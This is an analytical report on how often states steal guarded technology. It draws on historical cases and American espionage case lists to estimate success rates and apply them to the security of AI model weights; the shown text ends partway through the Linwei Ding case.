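# How often states steal guarded technology, and what this means for AI model weights

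## What counts as a state stealing a guarded technology

State theft of technology occurs when a government, or someone acting for its benefit, takes technical knowledge that its holder has tried to keep secret. Writers usually call this economic or industrial espionage when the victim is a company and tend to call it simply espionage when the victim is a weapons laboratory, though the methods overlap and many technologies have both civilian and military uses. The state may acquire drawings, a chemical recipe, a machine, or a person who knows how to run the machine. In the 2020s, governments and AI companies began to worry about theft of the files that hold a trained AI model. People estimating that risk often start from a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. That rate depends heavily on what they count as a case and what they count as success.

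### An old practice

Many industrial powers have stolen technology, often while they were behind. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) starts its short history of the practice with the monks who took the secret of silk-making out of China in the sixth century. Porcelain was a later example. Europeans had guessed poorly at how the Chinese made it. In 1712 the French Jesuit François Xavier d'Entrecolles visited the kilns at Jingdezhen, and he later described the process for readers at home. Atlas Obscura's *One of the Earliest Industrial Spies Was a French Missionary* quotes the historian Robert Finlay, who thinks the priest's superiors clearly sent him there to spy.

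France's campaign against Britain was bigger, and a government office ran it. Caprettini's *You Only Weave Twice. Espionage And Industrialization in 18th Century France* reports that the French Bureau of Commerce tried from 1730 to 1800 to acquire the new British industrial technologies, largely by bribing British inventors and entrepreneurs to move. One of its recruits, the exiled Manchester textile man John Holker, went back to England in 1751 to collect cloth samples for Louis XV. A Paris museum still holds the album he filled, and published a facsimile with Styles (2022) in *Textile Samples and Industrial Espionage in the 18th century*. Parliament had begun to legislate against this traffic in 1719. *On Early Technology Transfer*, from the heritage network ERIH, recounts that later Acts banned the export of essential tools and machines and restricted the travel of skilled workers. John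 Kay, the inventor of the flying shuttle, moved to France in 1746 all the same. The travel rules treated workers as part of the secret, because much of what a dyer or a steelmaker knew was tacit knowledge, which people hold through practice and documents do not fully convey.

Britain took tea-making technology from China. In 1848 the East India Company hired the Scottish botanist Robert Fortune, who toured Chinese tea works in disguise, wrote down the process and smuggled out plants and seeds to grow in India. The United States, in turn, took textile technology from Britain. Samuel Slater brought it across the Atlantic in 1789, and Kao and Tadepalli note that George Washington and Alexander Hamilton endorsed a programme aimed at the British textile industry.

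### Which technologies, which states, which routes

Most economic espionage concerns things that no government would make a great effort to get. One of the cases Kao and Tadepalli describe involves Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker. The head of operations at its plant in China passed the firm's pricing strategy to a local competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit. The case is weak evidence of how well a state does against a seriously defended target. The cases that bear on AI concern crown-jewel technology, which its holder specially protects because the holder would lose a major military or commercial lead if a rival had it. A case must meet both parts of this definition, since the theft of a valuable design from an open server, for example, is no evidence of whether guarding works.

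An attacker counts as a determined state if it makes a particular technology a collection priority and keeps trying after failures. This definition is hard to apply because most collection priorities are secret. China has published the broad fields it wants to lead, including the ten sectors of its 2015 Made in China 2025 plan, but a sector is much broader than a particular technology. The evidence of determination also has to be independent of the result, for instance collection orders in an archive or a string of failed attempts. If states are called determined because they succeeded, determined states will nearly always appear to succeed.

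States get guarded technology by three main routes. The first is through insiders, people with authorised access to the technology who take it or pass it on. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a study of Chinese espionage by a Washington technology-policy institute, distinguishes employees who take files when they leave, employees who stay and keep supplying an outside party, and employees who give someone else access. The second route is network intrusion, which means entering computer systems without authorisation to copy information. For example, hackers in China stole some of Google's source code in an attack the company announced in 2010.

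Acquisition covers purchase, partnership and hiring, and much of it is legal. ITIF retells an example from the journalist John Fialka, in which China demanded technology from the American aircraft maker McDonnell in exchange for doing business, along with the right to build ever larger pieces of the airliners it was buying. Better-made fuselages then began to appear on Chinese fighters. McDonnell agreed to the terms, though under pressure, so this is a transfer and not a theft. Kao and Tadepalli also leave forced technology transfer out of their data. Acquisition still matters here because a state that can buy what it wants has less reason to steal it, and because the holder's lead shrinks either way. Acquisition becomes theft when the buyer lies about who it is or hires someone for the documents they will bring along.

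A few cases fit none of the routes. In 2004 an employee of the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei, wearing a badge that listed his employer as "Weihua", went into a trade show in the middle of the night, took the cover off another company's networking device and photographed the circuits.

### Model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model behaves. To produce them, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through many thousands of specialised chips, often for months, while software gradually adjusts the numbers. The result is a set of files, and a copy of those files runs the model just as the original does, given suitable software and chips. Weights resemble blueprints in that both are compact records of a great deal of expensive work, which a thief can copy while the owner still has them. But weights are closer to the finished machine,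 because someone who takes them can use the model without knowing how to make one, while an engineer with a blueprint still has to build what it describes. Weights are also a poor guide to making the next model. For that, a rival would want the developer's algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge found in code, documents and people's heads. A defender of weights therefore has an unusually concentrated thing to protect, and researchers have proposed graded levels of protection for them.

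### Leaving, arriving, and being of use

The word "stolen" covers at least three events: information leaves the holder's control, it reaches the rival state, and the rival turns it into a working product or capability, which is called absorption. Each can happen without the next, and accounts of espionage often switch between them.

David Lee's case shows the first gap, between taking information and delivering it. Lee, a technical director at the American paint company Valspar, downloaded its trade secrets to a thumb drive. He meant to take them to the Shanghai office of Nippon Paint, a Japanese firm where he had accepted a vice-presidency, but the authorities arrested him before he could deliver anything. Kao and Tadepalli count this as unsuccessful because they call a case "successful" only if the information reached a beneficiary.

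That rule is sensible for measuring the damage to victims, which is their purpose, but "some beneficiary" is broad. Kao and Tadepalli say that many of the people in their data meant to found their own start-up or give the material to a small enterprise, while in other cases the culprit was a foreign university or a government agency. A theft can therefore count as a success under their definition even if no state was involved and nobody made the product. A press report that hackers "stole the design" of an aircraft usually establishes even less, only that data left a network, and it may not be clear which data.

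### The two American offences

Most lists of modern cases rest on American prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Before then, companies had dealt with trade secret theft mainly through civil lawsuits. The Act was first motivated by worries about France, which wanted a computer industry to compete with America's. American officials suspected it of spying to get one. The attention to China came in the 2000s.

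The Act created two crimes. Section 1831, economic espionage, applies to anyone who knowingly steals, copies or receives a trade secret "intending or knowing that the offense will benefit any foreign government", or such a government's instrumentality or agent. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Section 1832, theft of trade secrets, carries up to 10 years. The thief must intend to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and must intend or know that the theft will injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. Kao and Tadepalli describe section 1832 as covering domestic theft, but its wording has no such limit, so it also covers an engineer who steals for a private firm in Shanghai or Paris.

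Whether section 1831 covers a theft depends largely on the meaning of "benefit". In a 2025 ruling in the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, the federal judge Vince Chhabria held that the foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, that the thief need not have disclosed the secrets, and that the benefit could be reputational, strategic or tactical as well as economic. But the benefit must be to the government, which he distinguished from a benefit to China as a country and from Ding's own economic interests, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). Ding was convicted on seven counts under section 1831 and seven under section 1832, for the same files and acts. After the trial, Chhabria found too little evidence of a benefit to the government and threw out the section 1831 convictions but let the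 others stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

So a conviction under section 1831 or section 1832 does not settle whether a state received anything. Both sections also punish attempts and conspiracies as heavily as completed thefts, so a list of convictions mixes losses with failed attempts until someone separates them. The Act protects trade secrets, and prosecutors generally use older espionage laws when somebody passes on classified defence information, so a list built on the Act alone will miss many of the best-guarded technologies.

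### Three hard cases

Ji Wang came to the United States in 1998 to work for Corning, the glass and fibre-optics company. From 2002 to 2007 he worked on an $11.4 million project, funded by Corning and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to make optical fibres for high-powered lasers that could shoot down drones and missiles. He took hundreds of files from the project in July 2016, ten days after applying to the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese government programme that offered émigré scientists millions of dollars to return. He wanted to start his own speciality-fibre company in China. The Justice Department's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage* says he spent years negotiating with Chinese government entities that would have invested tens of millions of dollars in it and become shareholders. Investigators stepped in before he could open the business, and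 in November 2025 a jury convicted him under both sections of the Act.

A workable test is to count a theft as a state's if a state body commissioned it, agreed to pay for what came out of it, or received the material. A general policy of subsidising high-tech firms is not enough, because any engineer who stole files to start a company could then count as acting for the state. Wang's case narrowly meets the test. Government entities were negotiating for a stake in the company that was to use the files, but the Justice Department does not allege that they knew the files were stolen. The case counts as an attempt at state acquisition in which information left the holder and the rival built nothing. An engineer who takes files to a start-up and merely hopes for a grant counts as a commercial thief. His old employer has still lost the technology, so a company estimating its own risk should include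 such cases.

The Smyth Report raises a different problem because the United States government published it. This official account of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, came out within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted a single text that would show tens of thousands of former employees what they could and could not discuss, and officials expected the Soviet Union to learn most of the contents soon anyway. The report left out important engineering, but Soviet planners still found it very useful as a general guide to isotope separation methods, a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for thousands of new engineers.

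Reading the Smyth Report was not theft, because the US government had released that part of the secret on purpose and no defence had failed. The parts that Groves kept back remained guarded, and the agents who passed such material to Moscow were stealing it. Published and stolen knowledge both went into the first Soviet bomb, so spies cannot be given all the credit for it. Some AI developers likewise publish their model weights for anyone to download, and a state that downloads them has stolen nothing.

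The Soviet Union copied the B-29, the most advanced American bomber of the Second World War, although the United States had not published the design and nobody broke in to get it. Washington had turned down Soviet requests for the aircraft. In 1944 three B-29s, damaged or short of fuel after raids on Japanese targets, made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. The Soviet Union, then neutral in the war with Japan, interned the crews and kept the aircraft. Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to make a copy, and Tupolev's engineers took one apart and measured the pieces. They had to adapt the design to Soviet engines and to metal sheet that came in metric thicknesses. Their version, the Tu-4, flew in May 1947.

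The B-29 belongs in a count of technologies lost to rivals, because the Soviet Union got it against American wishes and built a working bomber from it. It would not appear in a count of attempted thefts, because the aircraft came down on Soviet soil by accident and no Soviet agent had to get past a guard to reach them.

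## What the recorded cases say about how often theft succeeds

Of the main lists of espionage cases, only Kao and Tadepalli's gives a success rate. They found 164 attempts to steal proprietary information from American firms and judged that in 126 of them, or 77%, the information reached a beneficiary. That rate covers only known attempts, and the targets were of every kind, from microchips to lawn sprinklers, so it isn't a reliable base rate for any given valuable secret.

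### Three lists of cases

The economists Kao and Tadepalli first searched CourtListener, a non-profit archive of American court filings, for the two sections of the Economic Espionage Act. They then went through roughly 3,000 Justice Department web pages and added lists that think tanks, journalists and legal scholars had compiled. Because many incidents never lead to a prosecution, they also searched news articles, company earnings calls and cybersecurity firms' announcements. They excluded thefts of customer data alone, such as passwords, reasoning that a firm's advantage over its competitors doesn't depend on it. They included thefts of pricing plans and other business information.

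The researchers used press releases and court documents to judge by hand whether each attempt had succeeded, and they call the distinction generally unambiguous. It seems to reflect a real difference, since the firms whose information got out lost revenue over the following years and the firms in the failed cases did not. In most of the failed cases, somebody noticed the attempt and stopped it in time. China was the beneficiary in 129 of the 164 cases.

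The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington has a longer but narrower list of 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Where it could identify the actor and the intent, Chinese military or government employees were directly involved in 49% of incidents and private Chinese citizens in 41%. The remaining 10% involved other people, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. Hacking accounted for 46% of incidents. The spies sought commercial technology in 54%, military technology in 29%, and information about civilian agencies or politicians in 17%.

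CSIS leaves out espionage against other countries, espionage against American firms in China, attempts to smuggle controlled goods to China, and more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese entities of stealing intellectual property. It does not give the share of incidents that succeeded, which would be hard to calculate because the entries are so unequal. One covers a Chinese army unit's intrusions at 115 American victims over about seven years, and another covers David Lee's downloads at the paint company Valspar. At least one campaign, against 23 gas pipeline companies, appears twice, under June 2012 and February 2013. Other entries have nothing to do with technology, such as the theft of data on 78.8 million people from the health insurer Anthem. CSIS describes the list as probably incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like", and warns that a rise in reported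 incidents may only reflect more frequent reporting.

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts people instead of incidents. It identifies 1,485 spies who operated on American soil between 1990 and 2019. Because its subject is immigration policy, it leaves out hackers working from abroad and anyone else who never entered the country. It also leaves out firms convicted of commercial espionage and people who faced only company lawsuits.

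Within those limits, he preferred to count too many people rather than too few. Of the 1,485 people, 815 had broken the Arms Export Control Act, which restricts the export of weapons and of information about them, and 281 of those had supplied people in Mexico, most likely drug cartels and other criminals. Excluding all 815 leaves 670 people, which is too few, because some of the exporters were passing on guarded technology. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, exported data on plasma technology for drones that he had developed under an Air Force contract. A count of people is also a poor guide to the number of thefts, let alone to how many succeeded, because six conspirators who steal one seed line are counted six times and an agent who delivers documents for ten years is counted once.

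Kao and Tadepalli drew on the CSIS and Cato lists for their own list, so agreement among the three would not be independent confirmation. All three also concern espionage against the United States, so a theft from a Dutch or Korean company would normally not appear in any of them.

### Correcting for the cases nobody hears about

Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge that the 164 attempts are not a random sample of all attempts. They write that the typical case may remain undetected, or a security firm may detect it and never tell anyone. If the sample were random, the true success rate would probably be between 70% and 83%.

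Selection bias can make the observed success rate too low if successful thefts go undiscovered, or too high if blocked attempts are never made public. The size of the error depends on how much more often one goes unrecorded than the other.

Suppose there were S successful attempts and F failed ones, and that a fraction a of the successes and a fraction b of the failures became known. Among the known cases, the odds of success are aS to bF. Multiplying those odds by b/a gives the true odds, S to F. We can therefore work out the true odds from the known cases if we know how much more or less likely a failure is to become known than a success, even if we don't know how many cases are hidden.

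Kao and Tadepalli count 126 successes and 38 failures, which puts the observed odds of success at 3.3 to 1. If failures are three times as likely as successes to become known, the true odds are 9.9 to 1 and the true success rate is about 91%. If failures are a third as likely as successes to become known, the true odds are 1.1 to 1 and the true success rate is about 53%.

| Chance that a failure becomes known, relative to a success | True odds of success | True success rate |
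|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 33 | 97% |
| 3 times | 9.9 | 91% |
| Equal | 3.3 | 77% |
| One third | 1.1 | 53% |
| One tenth | 0.33 | 25% |
| One thirtieth | 0.11 | 10% |

Insiders who fail to steal technology are probably easier to see than those who succeed. When agents arrest an engineer at the airport with the files in his luggage, the Justice Department issues a press release. An engineer who handed the files over five years ago and kept his job may leave no trace. Sting operations also add failures to the public record. In some of the cases Nowrasteh counted, law enforcement officers had pretended to represent a foreign government, so the attempt was certain to fail and almost certain to become public. He also suspects that amateurs get caught more often than trained intelligence officers. If so, the known cases are mainly evidence about the least capable thieves.

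Undetected success may be common in hacking too. Kao and Tadepalli quote a 2011 report in which the security firm McAfee claimed that all of the world's 2,000 largest companies had been compromised, and that some did not know it yet. McAfee had a commercial interest in this claim because it sold protection against hackers, and Kao and Tadepalli call the claim staggering.

Failed attempts also go unrecorded when nobody has a reason to announce them. A mail filter deletes a malicious message, or an employee turns down a suspiciously generous consulting offer and mentions it to no one. A company that catches someone copying files may simply dismiss him. Nowrasteh argues that the government keeps few spy cases secret, because prosecutors and the FBI want the publicity to deter others and justify their budgets. That is plausible for people the government has decided to charge, but it doesn't cover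 attempts that ended before any investigator heard of them.

The number of unrecorded failures depends on what counts as an attempt. If every malicious email counts, failures vastly outnumber successes and hardly any of them become public, so even the bottom row of the table could overstate the success rate. If an attempt means a months-long campaign against one company, or an insider who has already copied the files, a true rate of 10% is much harder to believe, because successes would have to be about thirty times as likely as failures to become known. Kao and Tadepalli's data mix insiders with hackers, and the right correction for one group is probably wrong for the other. The 77% shows at most that delivery was common among attempts serious enough to attract prosecutors or reporters.

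### One attempt and many

A company with something worth stealing also needs to know its chance of losing it over several years, during which a determined state may try again and again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1−p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1−p)^n

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The thief therefore has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Seven attempts are enough to make success more likely than not.

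This is why most attempts can fail while most targets still lose their secret in the end. Better security that cuts p from 10% to 1% lowers the risk that at least one of ten attempts succeeds from 65% to just under 10%. But if the state can make two hundred attempts at 1% each, the risk rises to 87%. Defenders therefore gain a good deal from making each attempt expensive, even when they can't make success impossible.

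Real attempts are seldom independent. If half of the targets have defences that the attacker cannot beat, and each attempt on the other half succeeds 20% of the time, the average is still 10% per attempt. But after ten attempts on each target, the attacker has succeeded against about 89% of the weak targets and none of the strong ones, which is 45% overall instead of the 65% the formula gives. Whenever targets differ in this way, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the share of targets the attacker will beat, because many of the repeated attempts are on targets that the attacker cannot beat.

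The assumption also fails when either side learns from earlier attempts. An attacker who fails may find out what stopped them and try another route, which raises p, or the defender may notice the failed attempt and close the remaining routes, which lowers it. Several attempts may also depend on the same thing, such as one agent network or one software flaw, so a single discovery would end them all.

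The modern lists give little help in estimating n. More than three-quarters of the incidents in Kao and Tadepalli's data are in industries that thieves targeted more than once, most often semiconductors, but this doesn't show how many times anyone went after the same secret. If a company quietly repelled nine attempts and lost to the tenth, the data would probably show one attempt and one success.

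### What the thief wrote down

A thief's own records can supply the missing denominator, because they include what the thief wanted and didn't get. The best-known records of this kind came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated stolen Western technology. In 1981 he began to work for French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. Weiss, who worked on technology policy in the White House at the time, writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that Vetrov photographed and handed over some 4,000 KGB documents. France shared them with the United States.

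Four years later the Pentagon published many of the figures in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985). The CIA seems to have written it. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told one recipient that the paper did not name the organisation that had prepared it but that he might "find the graphics and style familiar" (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, 1985).

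The collection programme belonged to the Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, which oversaw the development of all Soviet weapons. Design bureaus in 12 industries told the VPK what they needed from the West, and it turned their requests into a list of requirements, each naming an item and the organisation that was to get it. Many also gave a spending limit and a priority code, and some named the company or person who had the item. One requirement asked the KGB for technical documents on particular models of the IBM 370 computer. Another allowed up to 4.5 million rubles for an American memory-chip tester, which the Soviets acquired and copied. Each year the VPK set aside about half a billion rubles for such purchases and reported to the party leadership on how many requirements the collectors had met.

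These lists are evidence of determination whether or not the attempts succeeded. They also yield several success rates, which look inconsistent only because each measures something different.

In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requirements a year. Each year the collectors met roughly one-third of them, wholly or in part, and the rest remained targets. Over the five-year plan of 1976 to 1980, the collectors fully met more than 3,500 requirements. *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, by a US National Academies expert panel on export controls, puts that at 50% of the total, which implies about 7,000 requirements. Weiss gives a higher rate, two-thirds to three-quarters, but only for Line X, the KGB branch that collected technology. The other two rates cover all collectors, including military intelligence, the East European services, the trade ministry and the Academy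 of Sciences.

| What the rate counts | Period | Share met |
|---|---|---|
| VPK requirements, all collectors, wholly or partly met within a year | Early 1980s | About one-third |
| VPK requirements, all collectors, fully met by the end of a five-year plan | 1976–1980 | 50% |
| Requirements given to the KGB's Line X | From 1970 to about 1981 | Two-thirds to three-quarters |

The yearly and five-year rates give a rough check on the repeated-attempts formula. If every requirement had the same independent one-in-three chance of being met each year, the collectors would have met 87% of any year's list within five years. The actual five-year share was 50%, though the comparison isn't exact because that figure leaves out partial successes and includes requirements added late in the plan. Still, one would expect such a gap if some items were easy to get and others close to impossible.

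According to the same source, the Soviet and East European intelligence services met about 90% of the most significant requirements that anyone met each year, and trade and scientific bodies met most of the rest. This is not a success rate, because it leaves out the requirements that nobody met. The intelligence services' share of all fully met requirements was lower, at 60 to 70%.

The figures also have weaknesses. The National Academies panel warned that Soviet officials had reason to exaggerate when writing to their superiors. The Office of the Secretary of Defense took the two-thirds of requirements that went unmet each year as a strong sign that Western security and export controls were having an effect. Security and export controls must account for some of the unmet requirements, but the totals do not separate items they blocked from items no one tried to get. Soviet officials would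 also have counted some worthless products as met requirements. Weiss recounts that from 1982 the CIA used Vetrov's lists to feed the KGB doctored products, including computer chips that ended up in Soviet military equipment.

The files' evidence on detection is at least as valuable as the rates. Weiss writes that in the early 1970s a few American officials suspected an organised Soviet campaign, but those in charge of intelligence priorities told them there was no evidence of one. In the second half of that decade, Soviet collectors fully met about 700 requirements a year. Many of these were open or legal acquisitions, so the number of hidden thefts was smaller. The agents whom Western governments caught had often operated for a long time. The Office of the Secretary of Defense listed five who had worked in or near Western defence contractors. The American radar specialist William Bell had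 operated for three years, and the other four for between ten and nineteen. Successes like these evidently took a long time to become known, which supports the upper rows of the correction table for spies run by a professional service.

The end of the affair also shows that an estimate treating each officer's chance of success as independent would miss the possibility that one defector could stop nearly all of them at once. Once NATO governments had the names Vetrov supplied, they expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and Line X's operations in Europe collapsed.

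### Whether sprinklers, paint and seeds belong

All of these counts, especially the Soviet lists, mix well-guarded secrets with things that were barely guarded. Of the roughly 100,000 documents Moscow acquired in a year, about 90% were unclassified, and only 10 to 20% of those were under any corporate or government control. Soviet collectors went to scientific conferences and made heavy use of unclassified NASA papers. They also acquired about 10,000 classified documents a year, so they were getting past real defences too. Moscow regarded Western defence contractors as difficult targets and assigned them mainly to its intelligence services. No published figure gives the share of requirements aimed at those contractors that the services met.

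Soviet officials judged 5 to 10% of the 3,500 fully met requirements to be the most significant for military research, or about 175 to 350 items in five years. About 70% of these were probably classified or under some other government control. That is a large number of serious losses, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of equally important items the Soviets wanted and didn't get.

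The American lists have the same problem. CSIS lists cases involving paint, rice seed and sprinklers alongside cases involving data on the F-35 fighter and nuclear weapons test data that Chinese hackers took from a naval weapons station. Orbit's sprinkler prices fail both parts of the test for crown-jewel technology, because they gave the company no major lead and the manager who passed them on presumably needed them for her work. Valspar's paint secrets were worth more, but Lee could simply copy them, and he was taking them to a private company.

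The seed case is harder to classify. In 2013 American prosecutors accused six Chinese nationals of conspiring to steal seed secrets from DuPont, Monsanto and LG Seeds for a Beijing agricultural firm. A seed line can take years to breed and can give its owner a large commercial lead, so it may well pass the test of value. But it is much harder to guard than a document in a vault, because it has to be planted in a field. CSIS names a company as the beneficiary and mentions no state body that commissioned the theft or received the seeds, so on that description the case belongs with commercial theft.

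Kao and Tadepalli's success rate is still 77% (125 of 162) without the two most trivial cases, the sprinkler success and the paint failure. Removing them doesn't make the 77% a rate for guarded technology, because the data don't measure how well each victim protected its technology. The data do suggest that thieves mostly pursued valuable targets. In over half the cases, the victim was among the three largest listed companies in its industry, and 88% of the targeted industries made things with both civilian and military uses, compared with 47% of industries in general. But technology must also be well protected to count as guarded, and big companies often keep valuable files where thousands of employees can open them.

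For that reason the paint and sprinkler cases shouldn't be dismissed altogether. A company that keeps an extremely valuable secret behind ordinary office security is in much the same position as Valspar, and a determined state would be a far more capable thief than Lee was. For a secret behind strong defences, the pooled 77% is probably too high as a success rate per attempt, because most of the successes it counts came against weaker protection. The chance of losing such a secret eventually could still be higher than 77%, because a state will keep trying to steal it for years. A list of attempts can't settle this, because that would take a count with one entry for each guarded technology, including those that were never lost.

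## Theft by insiders

An insider already has permission to see the technology, so locks and passwords meant for strangers do little against them. But the theft can still fail at any of several steps. The insider has to decide to steal, whether they approach a foreign buyer themselves or a recruiter persuades them. They need access, either their own or an accomplice's. They then have to copy the material, get it to the buyer and stay undetected for as long as they mean to continue.

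Brian Scott Orr, a civilian computer engineer at a US Air Force laboratory, took sensitive technical data but failed to deliver it to China. He had worked on the network that controls military satellites. When the Air Force withdrew his access in 2011, he retired and took the data with him. He sold two thumb drives of it for $5,000 to an undercover FBI agent who he believed represented China. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) recounts the case in a study for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security.

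Tai Shen Kuo, a furniture importer in Louisiana, had no security clearance but got classified information by befriending people who did. One of them was Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon who hoped for a job in Kuo's planned consulting firm. Bergersen once waited in a car while Kuo sat in a restaurant copying out a classified report. Bergersen thought the information was going to Taiwan, but Kuo was sending it to China. The FBI found Kuo through the address book of another suspected spy. It then arrested him at the home of James Fondren, which led it to investigate Fondren and discover that he was Kuo's second source at the Pentagon. Someone who steals alone leaves much less of a trail than a network like this, in which one member can lead investigators to the next.

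### Americans who spied, 1947 to 2015

Herbig's study covers 209 American citizens. Most had been convicted of espionage or a related offence, but she also included people who defected, died or struck a plea bargain if there was clear evidence that they had spied or tried to. She grouped them by the year they began.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
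| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Were recruits | 49% | 36% | 41% |
| Passed information to someone | 91% | 61% | 72% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Money was the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties were the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |

Foreign intelligence officers recruited 57 of these people, just over a quarter of the total. Friends and relatives recruited another 30, and the rest volunteered. The true share of volunteers may be lower, because volunteers are more likely to be caught. Most often they contacted a foreign embassy, and the FBI watches the entrances of the embassies they are most likely to approach.

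Money was the most common motive in every period, but 68% of those who began spying after 1990 were paid nothing, in many cases because the authorities stopped them before they could deliver anything. By then, divided loyalties, which Herbig defines as putting another country or cause ahead of the United States, had become almost as common a motive as money. Disgruntlement, usually over treatment at work, came third. Coercion, such as blackmail, was the main motive for only five people, all of whom began before 1980. Herbig's coders had to judge motives from published accounts, and they warn that spies tend to describe their own motives generously once caught.

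The authorities caught 54 of the 209 before they passed on any information. Of the 155 who passed information, about three-quarters spied for at least a year, and 56 for five years or more. At least part of the decline in long careers, which Herbig finds "heartening", comes from the data ending in 2015. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by then, and a skilled spy who began in 2005 might still have been spying undetected. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn had spied for Cuba for 30 years when the FBI arrested them in 2009.

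The 72% in the table is close to Kao and Tadepalli's 77% for attempts on American companies, and it has the same weakness, since it covers only known spies. It is also weak evidence about technology theft, because most of the 209 spies dealt in government secrets, such as war plans and the names of agents. A few gave their secrets to the press. Only about a quarter of the most recent group had scientific or professional jobs.

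### Abdul Qadeer Khan and the Urenco centrifuge

Urenco is a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that concentrate the isotope needed for reactors and bombs. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, went to work for one of its Dutch subcontractors in 1972. He was cleared only for less sensitive work, but his employer let him visit the enrichment plant at Almelo. In May 1974 India tested its first nuclear device, and Khan later wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to help build a bomb. Soon after writing, in the autumn of 1974, he spent 16 days at Almelo helping to translate German design documents for an advanced centrifuge.

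Khan took designs for two types of centrifuge back to Pakistan, and he knew which European companies supplied the parts. There is no reliable count of the pages he took. A colleague, Frits Veerman, saw secret drawings at Khan's house and told his superiors, who did little. In October 1975, after Khan had asked suspicious questions at a trade fair, his employer moved him to other work. He left for Pakistan that December and did not return to his job. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said decades later that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could keep watching him.

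A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983 for attempted espionage. An appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because the authorities had not served the summons properly. By then Pakistan was enriching uranium in centrifuges based on the stolen designs, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Khan volunteered, but Pakistan's government accepted his offer while he still had access and received the designs, so the theft became a state's. The case also shows that detection does little good if nobody acts on it. Several people had suspected Khan before he left, and he still took enough to start an enrichment programme.

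### Xu Yanjun and GE Aviation

Xu Yanjun was an officer in the Jiangsu province branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. He wanted to know how the American engine maker GE Aviation built fan blades and their casing out of composite material, which makes an engine lighter. No rival had matched the design.

In 2017 a university in Nanjing invited a GE engineer to give a talk. Xu met him there, using a false name and posing as an official of a science association, and the engineer received $3,500 and his travel costs. The FBI learned of the trip and confronted the engineer later that year. He and GE agreed to cooperate. Over the following months Xu asked for increasingly specific technical information, and the engineer replied with material that GE and the FBI had prepared. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop and arranged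 to meet him in Europe, where Xu hoped to copy them.

Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived for the meeting in April 2018, and Belgium extradited him to the United States. A jury in Ohio convicted him in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets. He received a 20-year sentence, but the United States released him in a prisoner exchange with China in November 2024.

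In this case, the state directed the attempt from the beginning. As far as the public record shows, almost no guarded fan technology reached China through this engineer. The attempt counts as a failure, but it is weak evidence that companies can stop such attempts by themselves, because GE had help from a counterintelligence service that already knew whom to talk to.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that link thousands of AI chips into a single supercomputer. His job gave him access to internal documents about Google's own chips, called TPUs, and the Nvidia chips it also used. The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, describes in detail what he did with the documents, drawing largely on the trial.

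He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the Notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He began uploading in May 2022, the same month he spoke to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that soon offered him the job of chief technology officer. He uploaded more than 14,000 pages, and prosecutors said 2,425 of them contained trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, these pages described the architecture of the chips, the software that lets them communicate and a custom network card.

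Ding left Rongshu in 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan. At an investors' event in Beijing that November, while still a Google employee, he stood in front of a slide with a promise to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. While he was in China, an intern scanned Ding's badge at Google's California office to make it look as if Ding was there.

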